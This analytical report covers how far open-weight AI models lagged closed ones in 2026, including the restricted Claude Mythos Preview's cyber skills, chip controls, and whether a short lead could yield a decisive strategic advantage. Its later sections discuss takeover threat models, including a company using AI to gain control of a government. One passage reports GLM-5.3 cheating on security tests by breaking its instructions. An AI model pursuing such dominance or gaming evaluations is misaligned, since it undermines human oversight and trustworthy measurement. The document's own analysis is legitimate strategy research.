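Meta released Muse Spark, its first reasoning model, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4, just over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo and nearly 19 months after o1-preview. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 on a general index of AI ability, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself, so Meta's earlier tricks with Llama 4 are less of a concern.

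The model's results were uneven. It scored 89.5% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, according to Kahn, while the three leaders scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. It had the best score on a hard health test and the second-best on a test of understanding images. On realistic office work, it was rated 1427, against 1676 for GPT-5.4. If those ratings work as they do in chess, judges would prefer GPT-5.4's work about four times out of five. Meta acknowledged weaknesses in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

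Meta then released a new version roughly every month from July. The table's July and August scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), and its September scores from *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Artificial Analysis revised its index several times during the year, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The April model, for example, scored just 43 on the index used in July.

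| Meta's model | Release in 2026 | Meta's score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (limited preview) | September | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| Muse Wonder | October | 44 | 58 | 14 |

Version 1.3 matched the score of Claude Fable 5, which had come out just under three months earlier. By that measure, Meta had roughly met Zuckerberg's target 14 months after he set it.

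Meta seemed to fall back in October, but much of the change probably comes from the index used to measure it. Muse Wonder, which Meta had described as "pushing the frontier", scored 44, which was 14 points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. That comparison uses Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and the leader's score from two weeks earlier. Artificial Analysis (2026) had just rebuilt the index so that 60% of the weight fell on tests with private questions or answers, and the gap between open-weight models and the leader jumped from 3 points to 12 at the same time. Either the old tests overstated the followers' abilities or the new ones happen to cover what they do worst. Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which came first on one of the nine tests in the new index, so Muse Wonder's score may understate what Meta can do.

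### Did the hires make the difference?

More computing power is a poor explanation for Muse Spark. Meta already had many chips when it made Llama 4, and it described Muse Spark as small and fast by design. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reports that its new methods reach the same ability as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halve the compute needed about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes about 27 months, but Meta says it took nine. Meta must have been catching up on what other developers already knew, unless Maverick was so inefficient that almost any change would have helped.

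That knowledge could have come with the new staff, but some of it was already public. DeepSeek had published how it trained R1 11 weeks before Llama 4 came out, and several companies had built reasoning models without hiring anyone from OpenAI that we know of. Much of the jump from 18 to 52 must come from adding reasoning, since Maverick had none, and Meta would surely have added it within a year whoever it employed. The case that the hires mattered is stronger for pretraining, because the leading companies publish much less about it. Meta credits its savings there to better architecture, optimisation and choice of data, and doesn't mention the hires. As *Life After Llama* points out, Meta also didn't disclose the model's size, training data or methods, so outsiders can't trace any particular improvement to a particular person.

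Another possible test is whether the model was good at what the new hires were good at. When the hires became public, Semafor guessed from their résumés that Meta was working on reasoning models that could handle images and voice. Muse Spark turned out to be strong on reasoning and images and weak on coding, where Meta had hired fewer specialists. This mildly supports the hiring theory. But Meta makes smart glasses and runs Instagram, so it would have wanted a model that understands images anyway, and would have hired accordingly.

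Comparing Meta with DeepSeek doesn't show how hiring affects a company's speed, because Meta hired so heavily as a result of already being behind. It hired far more people from OpenAI than DeepSeek did and took more than four times as long to produce a reasoning model. Isolating the effect of the hires would require comparing Meta with a version of itself that had the same chips and papers but kept its old staff, which nobody can observe. The hires probably saved Meta some months, mainly by helping it avoid failed pretraining experiments. They are unlikely to have saved it years, because so much of the method was public.

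Compute probably mattered more for the later models. Meta says in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it trained them at its new Prometheus data centre, which draws about a gigawatt of power, and attributes their better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger base models. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new index, two points more than Muse Wonder, even though American export controls limit the chips Moonshot can buy.

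## Open-weight models and the restricted Claude Mythos in 2026

In 2026, the best open-weight models were mostly three to six months behind the best closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. That spring, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber skills. In Anthropic's own tests, an open-weight model came close to those skills after about four months, so the restriction doesn't seem to have slowed rivals much. A chip shortage could slow them more, but the US rule most likely to cause one didn't take effect until November.

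### What the measurements found

Epoch AI and Raschka measure the lag on general indexes that combine many tests, while *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 separate tests. Two government bodies have also compared individual open-weight models with earlier closed ones: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is Zhipu's international name.

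| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), all skills | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | 4 months |
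| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

All of these gaps are backward-looking. Epoch AI calculated its two general averages in different ways. In the October 2025 study, it measured the lag at each score that open-weight models had reached and averaged the results. It summarises that average as around three months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In the 2026 study, it took the best open-weight model available on each day, found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better, and averaged the days in between. The second average includes the weeks when no new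 open-weight model came out and the gap grew by a day every day.

Raschka's figures show the same growth in the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because the model hadn't changed in those 29 days.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from how catching up is defined. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score would raise the 2026 average lag from four months to six. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026, which was higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). Under the stricter rule, it was at least five months behind when it was released. Epoch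 AI's rule can treat a two-point difference as a tie, which gives a shorter lag.

The rule used to measure the gap also affects the result for older models. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, while Epoch AI rated it on par with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The choice of test matters more. CAISI ran several models itself, so their scores on public tests can be compared with their scores on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite small programs in another programming language.

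| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS AIME 2025) | Public | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

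The maths test can't show much of a gap because every model gets nearly every question right. GLM-5.2 was about six points behind GPT-5.5 on software repair and 36 points behind on PortBench. Zhipu had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

Training on the test questions, or on very similar tasks, may explain part of this but not all of it. Among closed models, Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on software repair but lost to it by 17 points on PortBench. The two tests evidently measure somewhat different skills, so a drop from one to the other doesn't prove that a developer trained on the answers.

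The 17-test study has a similar problem. Its largest gap was in reasoning, but all three reasoning tests were private, so the data can't separate the effect of the skill being tested from the effect of keeping the questions private. The scores also vary in quality. A single independent tester ran every model on six of the tests, but on Humanity's Last Exam, every score that marked an open-weight model catching up came from public or self-reported sources, which could make the gap on public tests look too short. Leaks could also favour closed models. To test one on the ARC-AGI puzzles, the testers have to send the supposedly private questions to its developer's own service, while open-weight models usually run on somebody else's computers.

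Despite these flaws, the public and private tests showed nearly the same trend over time, even though they shared no questions. The paper speculates that the gap is larger on real work than on any of the tests, because the big closed developers have more business customers and learn from the problems those customers run into. This idea fits the PortBench result fairly well.

The figures also depend on which models count. Raschka includes only closed models that the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, matched a score that Claude Fable 5 reached at its release on 9 June. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high in April, counting it would lengthen Ergo's lag by 63 days, to about eight months. People who can't use Chinese open-weight models for legal or security reasons face a lag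 almost twice as long as people who can. In the 17-test study, by contrast, counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference after July 2024, because they were usually the first to catch up.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its rivals

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make it generally available. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that would use it to find and fix such weaknesses. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so the working-copy lag is measured from March or earlier.

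| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | 63 |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | 100 |
| 14 August | Zhipu announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
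| 6 October | Anthropic lets security professionals apply for three levels of access to its newer models | 182 |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the June expansion. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. That forecast looked wrong within weeks. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No model before Mythos Preview had completed the attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter security puzzles.

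But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In May it tested a newer version, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete a second, harder one. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, took this to mean that the model had gained new skills in the month since its launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's partners had been using the newer version since 7 April. GPT-5.5 had therefore roughly matched only the early version, and many of the tests used to compare them were too easy to reveal a difference.

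The difference was clear on harder tests. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known weaknesses into working attacks, and GPT-5.5 at 41%. But GPT-5.5 scored higher on CAISI's set of security puzzles, at 71% to 66%.

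A closed rival seems to have fully caught up by July. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on AISI's simulated networks. That puts the lag for closed models at under four months, and 16 days for the puzzles.

Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, may have been small initially. Its partners reported far more flaws than usual that spring, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received results from Mythos Preview that contained one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's clearer advantages in finding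 flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

### When open-weight models caught up

AISI warned in July that the recent lag of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview. At first they fell short, with GLM-5.2, released in June, scoring 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. Kimi K3 did better in July, but a joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind the leading models. It reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

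GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced on 14 August (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), came much closer to Mythos Preview. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that models with cyber skills similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the scores from Anthropic's two tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On the second test, a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed them all.

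These differences are small enough to be luck. If the 410 attempts were independent, two equally good models would typically differ by about ten successes by chance alone. The uncertainty is larger than that because each model made repeated attempts at the same 41 weaknesses.

The lag was 129 days if measured to Zhipu's announcement, one day less than R1 took to match o1-preview. GLM-5.3 was certainly available by 17 September, when CAISI published an assessment of it, and the lag to that date was about five and a half months. By either measure, an open-weight model arrived before the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast.

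Epoch AI's cyber index is less clear evidence of whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 has the highest score of any open-weight model on the index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That means mid-March to mid-April, around the time of Mythos Preview, if the gap is counted back from the October publication date, but January or February, before Mythos Preview came out, if it is counted back from the August announcement. If the August date is the right starting point, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's two tests but not on Epoch AI's broader index.

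GLM-5.3's scores may also overstate its abilities. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, the model got some answers by breaking its instructions, although it also completed multi-stage attacks. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject. It competes with Zhipu, has accused it of distillation, and argues in the same analysis that Zhipu released the model without meaningful safeguards. However, the result is more believable because admitting that a cheaper rival had nearly matched its restricted model wasn't obviously good for Anthropic's business.

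### Did restricted access slow the copying?

Mythos Preview apparently took no longer to copy than other models, which suggests that limiting access did not work well. AISI had measured cyber lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026, so Mythos Preview's lag of four to five and a half months is normal or a bit short.

The lag looks even shorter given the size of the jump. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, closed models on the old trend would have reached its level in November 2026. Open-weight models, following four to seven months later, would have matched it between March and June 2027. Even if the jump was worth only three months, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the earliest date for open-weight models would have been November 2026. If Anthropic's tests are a fair guide, Zhipu reached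 that level in August, so its engineers must have progressed faster than before.

Limiting access blocks only some of the routes to a capability. Rivals couldn't collect Mythos Preview's answers for distillation or study how it behaved. They could still do their own research, and they knew from Anthropic's announcement that such a model was possible. OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in the 16 days before it released GPT-5.5, so it must already have been doing similar work. After GPT-5.5's release, other companies had another strong model to learn from. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu turned to other American models when Fable's safeguards hindered it.

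Kimi K3 is the best evidence that restrictions slow copying. When its weights came out, it was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, about level with GPT-5.5, but its cyber skills were much further behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on another model's answers presumably learns less about subjects the other model refuses to help with. If so, the safeguards on all the leading public models probably mattered more than the limited release of one model.

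Moonshot may also have worked less on cyber skills. GLM-5.3 supports this simpler explanation, since Zhipu built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from further training. Within 59 days of GLM-5.2's release, Zhipu's score on Anthropic's second test had risen from zero to nearly that of Mythos Preview. The missing cyber skills were apparently not very hard to add once a company with a good base model tried.

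Safeguards and limited access should make the lag longer for cyber skills than for general ability, but the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills and four for general ability. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind in cyber skills and six months behind overall.

If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, Zhipu might have caught up a month or two sooner by training on the model's answers, though nobody can know for certain. The restriction could hardly have delayed rivals much longer than that, because a partial substitute was on sale after 16 days. It did give defenders time to work before attackers had a similar model, and Anthropic says its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

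### Chips as a brake on followers

A developer can't stop its rivals from doing their own research, but a government can limit the chips they use. Chinese companies have partly got around American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this route by requiring data centres to get a licence for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by the Business Times (2026) in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

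Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If a model is L months behind when it comes out, and the next arrives R months later, the average gap over that period is

L + R ÷ 2

because the gap grows by a month every month. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind at release. With a major release every six months, the average gap would be 2 + 3 = 5 months. With one every 12 months it would be 2 + 6 = 8, and it would reach 14 months just before each new release. A company with fewer chips would probably also produce weaker models, which would increase L as well.

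This calculation is for one company, while the lag for open-weight models as a whole depends on whichever company is in front. A delay at Moonshot therefore matters less if Zhipu or DeepSeek releases something good in the meantime. But the new rule affects them all. If every Chinese developer had dropped out before December, the best remaining open-weight model would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag on Raschka's index would have been 177 days instead of 93. Amazon and other companies outside China therefore set a rough limit on how much chip controls can lengthen the open-weight lag.

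Chinese developers have also used much less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, over 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 scored less than two points below GPT-5 on the general index and came out under six months later. Moonshot probably needed less computing power partly because of better public methods and distillation, an advantage only followers have. A company with a tenth of the chips can apparently repeat what the leaders did a few months ago, but that doesn't mean it could have done so first.

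It is too early to see the rule's effect. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before it took effect, and a model that comes out this winter may have finished most of its training before that date. Moonshot's forecast is a worst case, and the company would like the rule relaxed. But the direction of the forecast is very plausible, since chips were also the main obstacle for the companies that tried to copy GPT-3.

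### Is the gap widening?

The strongest evidence for a widening gap is the 17-test study, which found that the gap had grown since January 2025 on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's average also rose, from about three months to four, but this means little because the methods differ and four months is well within the earlier study's margin of error. The gap in points barely changed, from 7 to 8.

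The trend in the 17-test study is harder to dismiss, but it starts from R1, which was an unusually fast copy, so any later period would probably look slow by comparison. On Raschka's index, however, R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at its release, compared with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B before it, and 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro after it. By that measure, the leading Chinese models of late 2026 were closer to the frontier than R1 had been. The index may have the usual bias of public tests, though, and when Artificial Analysis moved its main index towards private questions in the autumn, the open-weight models fell much further behind.

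The lag in cyber skills doesn't show a steady trend. AISI's estimate of it fell between 2025 and mid-2026, and Epoch AI's October estimate is near the top of AISI's newer range. The two organisations use different tests, so this isn't good evidence that the gap has widened again.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, if the leaders speed up. On Raschka's index, the best public score rose from about 323 on 9 June to about 337 on 1 September, a gain of 14 points in 84 days. It then rose 31 points in 93 days, to 368 on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, so it is 31 points behind. Moonshot would need about six months to reach 368 at the leaders' summer pace, or about three at their autumn pace. Both estimates assume that every point is equally hard to gain, which may not be true.

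The lag on public tests has most likely been stable since 2024, at two to six months depending on the model and the method. The lag on private tests is longer and may well have grown since R1. If the leaders keep up their autumn pace while the new rule cuts Chinese companies off from rented chips, the lag should start to grow on public tests too, probably during 2027.

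## How much a lead is worth when rivals copy it in months

A four-month lead is worth little while AI research moves at its usual pace. It could be worth much more if the leader has found a way to do research several times faster. Whether fast copying rules out a decisive strategic advantage depends mostly on how large that speed-up could be and whether rivals would soon have it too.

### The case against lasting dominance

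The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI project could advance faster than the rest of the world. In a 2008 debate with the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued, among other things, that AI teams that traded parts and data would beat a team that built everything itself. In his 2014 post *I Still Don't Get Foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superhuman AI), he asked how one small project could innovate faster than everyone else put together, given that everyone is already trying hard to innovate. He thinks of intelligence as many separate abilities, so he considers it unlikely that one discovery would improve them all.

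Fast copying makes Hanson's argument stronger. Even if one discovery did improve everything, its finder would have it alone for only a few months.

In a 2014 comment on KatjaGrace's reading-group post, Christiano estimated what a large productivity lead would be worth. If a project with a budget of $1 billion a year became 10,000 times as productive, it would match what the rest of the world gets for $10 trillion, which is still a modest share of total output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano also thought others were more likely to seize a very rich firm's assets than the firm was to steal theirs.

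He did allow that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up owning 90% of them. He thought this was unlikely, but he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in abilities could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

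The atomic bomb gives the sceptics some support, because the United States had the only ones for 49 months and didn't take over the world. Commenters on the same post disagreed about whether it could have. One thought an early attack on Soviet cities might have worked. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities wouldn't have defeated it.

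### Comparing the lag with the takeoff

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that whether a lag is long or short depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible, because the gaps in the historical races he listed were about that long.

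Astral Codex Ten describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them, and up to another year to become significantly superhuman. If this takeoff lasted four years, a rival four months behind would start it when the leader was a twelfth of the way through. The same lead could be worth much more near the end, because the last four months could contain far more progress than the first four.

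### A model of one missing piece

Suppose that a leader and a rival are level, and that each makes one month of ordinary progress per month. The leader then finds a missing piece that multiplies its research speed by m, and the rival copies it after L months. By then the leader has made mL months of ordinary progress and the rival has made L, so the leader is ahead by

(m − 1) × L

months of ordinary progress. The rival now works m times as fast too, so it will reach the leader's present position in

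(m − 1) × L ÷ m

calendar months. With L = 4 and m = 5, the leader is 16 months ahead in ordinary progress but only 3.2 months ahead in time.

The lead in time is always shorter than L. If the piece makes research 100 times as fast, the leader still ends up slightly less than four months ahead. Fast copying therefore limits how long the rival must wait, no matter how good the discovery is. But it limits the gap in ability much less, since the same speed-up would put the leader 396 months of ordinary progress ahead.

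The usual way of measuring lags would miss this difference. When the rival copies the piece in month four, it is where the leader was after 0.8 months, so the backward-looking gap is 3.2 months, which is unremarkable for 2026. Without copying the piece, the rival would have needed another 16 months to reach the leader's month-four position.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he restated the argument but withdrew an important part of it.

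He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thinks that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others in technology could plausibly have conquered them. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a country or company could gain the same advantage in 0.3 to 3 years. Technology companies fairly often have leads of that length, and the low end is about the typical imitation lag in AI today. If a company started the takeoff with such a lead and kept it for a few years, it might be able to take over the world.

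He mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If a company is 30 ideas ahead when everyone finds ten a year, it has a three-year lead. If everyone then starts finding 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 300 ideas that nobody else had.

Kokotajlo compares the companies to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp. When each company's progress comes from its own ideas, the car that enters three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, and the distance between them grows. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks a lot. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning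 a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

His 30 years also give a benchmark for the model. Thirty years is 360 months of progress, so with a four-month lag the missing piece would have to make research 91 times as fast to match that. The comparison is loose because a month of AI research isn't the same as a month of general technological progress, but a fivefold speed-up that rivals copy in four months falls far short.

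Kokotajlo still thinks there are some ways to achieve dominance. He thinks it would probably be enough for one company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism, with AI's help.

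Kokotajlo has also pointed to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Other commenters on KatjaGrace's post objected that the Spanish had many local allies and carried diseases that killed their opponents. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find local allies too. That is a fair point, but it means the required lead depends heavily on how divided everyone else is, and we can't learn that from any model of research speed.

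### Secrecy, rising speed and chips

The basic model leaves out several things that could make the lead much larger or smaller. The table keeps m at 5 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lead in ordinary progress | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, four-month lag | 16 months | 3.2 months |
| Secrecy extends the lag to ten months | 40 months | 8 months |
| Speed later rises to 50 through each developer's own work | About 160 months | 3.2 months |
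| Speed later rises to 50 through shared progress | 16 months | 0.3 months |
| Rival has less compute, at the moment it copies | 18 months | 6.8 months |
| Rival has less compute, a year after it copies | 46 months | 17.6 months |

The ten-month lag includes an assumed six months from keeping the piece secret, in line with Cottier's estimate for GPT-3. But a company that keeps its best technology secret by not selling it has less money to spend on chips, and competitors that sell theirs may overtake it. Kokotajlo thinks a company could rely on investors' money for a few years. That would be harder in an economy growing very quickly, because an investor who is rich this year might be poor by next year's standards. A company could instead sell the answers and hide the method, as OpenAI did with o1, although competitors could still use the answers to train their own models, which is called distillation.

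The middle rows show Kokotajlo's two cars. Whether the later acceleration is private or shared makes a huge difference. For AI companies, a model that speeds up research is also a product, so a leader that sells it gives its rivals much of the same speed-up. A leader that keeps its best model for its own researchers looks more like the car that entered the ramp first.

If progress accelerates quickly enough, even a 3.2-month lead can be decisive. To illustrate Bostrom's point with numbers, suppose each doubling of ability takes half as long as the one before, and the first takes six months. The next takes three months, then one and a half, and the whole series fits into a year. When the leader reaches the end, a rival 3.2 months behind on the same path is at month 8.8 and hasn't quite finished its second doubling. In practice something would stop the series, such as a shortage of chips, but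 the leader could be far ahead by then.

The last two rows use an estimate from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China in total. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speed-up is smaller than the compute advantage because each additional experiment run at the same time helps less.

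On these figures the leader should pull further away every year, and so far that hasn't happened. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. AI Futures Project raises the same puzzle, and part of its answer is that both countries split their chips among many companies and uses. Followers also keep copying after the first copy, which the basic model ignores. A simple way to include this is to let the follower recover a fixed share c of the gap G each month:

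monthly change in G = leader's speed − follower's own speed − c × G

If the leader's speed is 1 and the follower's own speed is 1 ÷ 1.9, or 0.53, the gap stays at four months when c is about 0.12. This means the follower copies about 12% of the gap each month.

Suppose AI makes both developers' research five times as fast. The gap, measured in months of ordinary progress, stays at four if copying speeds up equally, but grows to 20 if copying stays at 12% a month. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, which would favour the leader. Distillation may be an exception, since MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its collection to a new Claude model.

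A lead in chips should last longer than a lead in methods. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI would very likely fall within those years. The long lag in copying EUV machines supports his first claim. If the second is also right, the slow copying of chipmaking technology could protect a lead in software that rivals would otherwise copy in months.

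### How much AI is speeding up AI research

So far m has been an invented number. In practice, a large m would most likely come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Several developers published evidence about this in 2026.

A rough formula helps in reading it. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes

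m = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

times as fast. To reach m = 5, AI would have to take over 80% of the work.

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Putting 26% into the formula gives m = 1.35. With a four-month lag, that is a lead of 1.4 months of progress, or about one month in time. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people may still have contributed to the work Claude led. On the other hand, Claude may also help with the other 74%, and it may run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

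*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) looked at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the ones they were given in October without help, compared with 23% in March. If all research consisted of such tasks, and failed attempts wasted nothing, 46% would give m = 1.85. Both assumptions are generous. The success rate also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and the slowest part of a project can hold up the rest.

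In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, of Epoch AI, said he didn't think earlier posts by both companies were strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. He was most struck that spending by OpenAI's researchers on Codex, its coding agent, had been doubling every month, though even that might partly reflect a switch from ChatGPT. He also doubted that people inside the companies had seen a particular alarming result that outsiders hadn't, but said he couldn't be sure.

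Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt (2026) in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. This suggests that the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to m. Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu sounded more impressed in an interview published in late November, and called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

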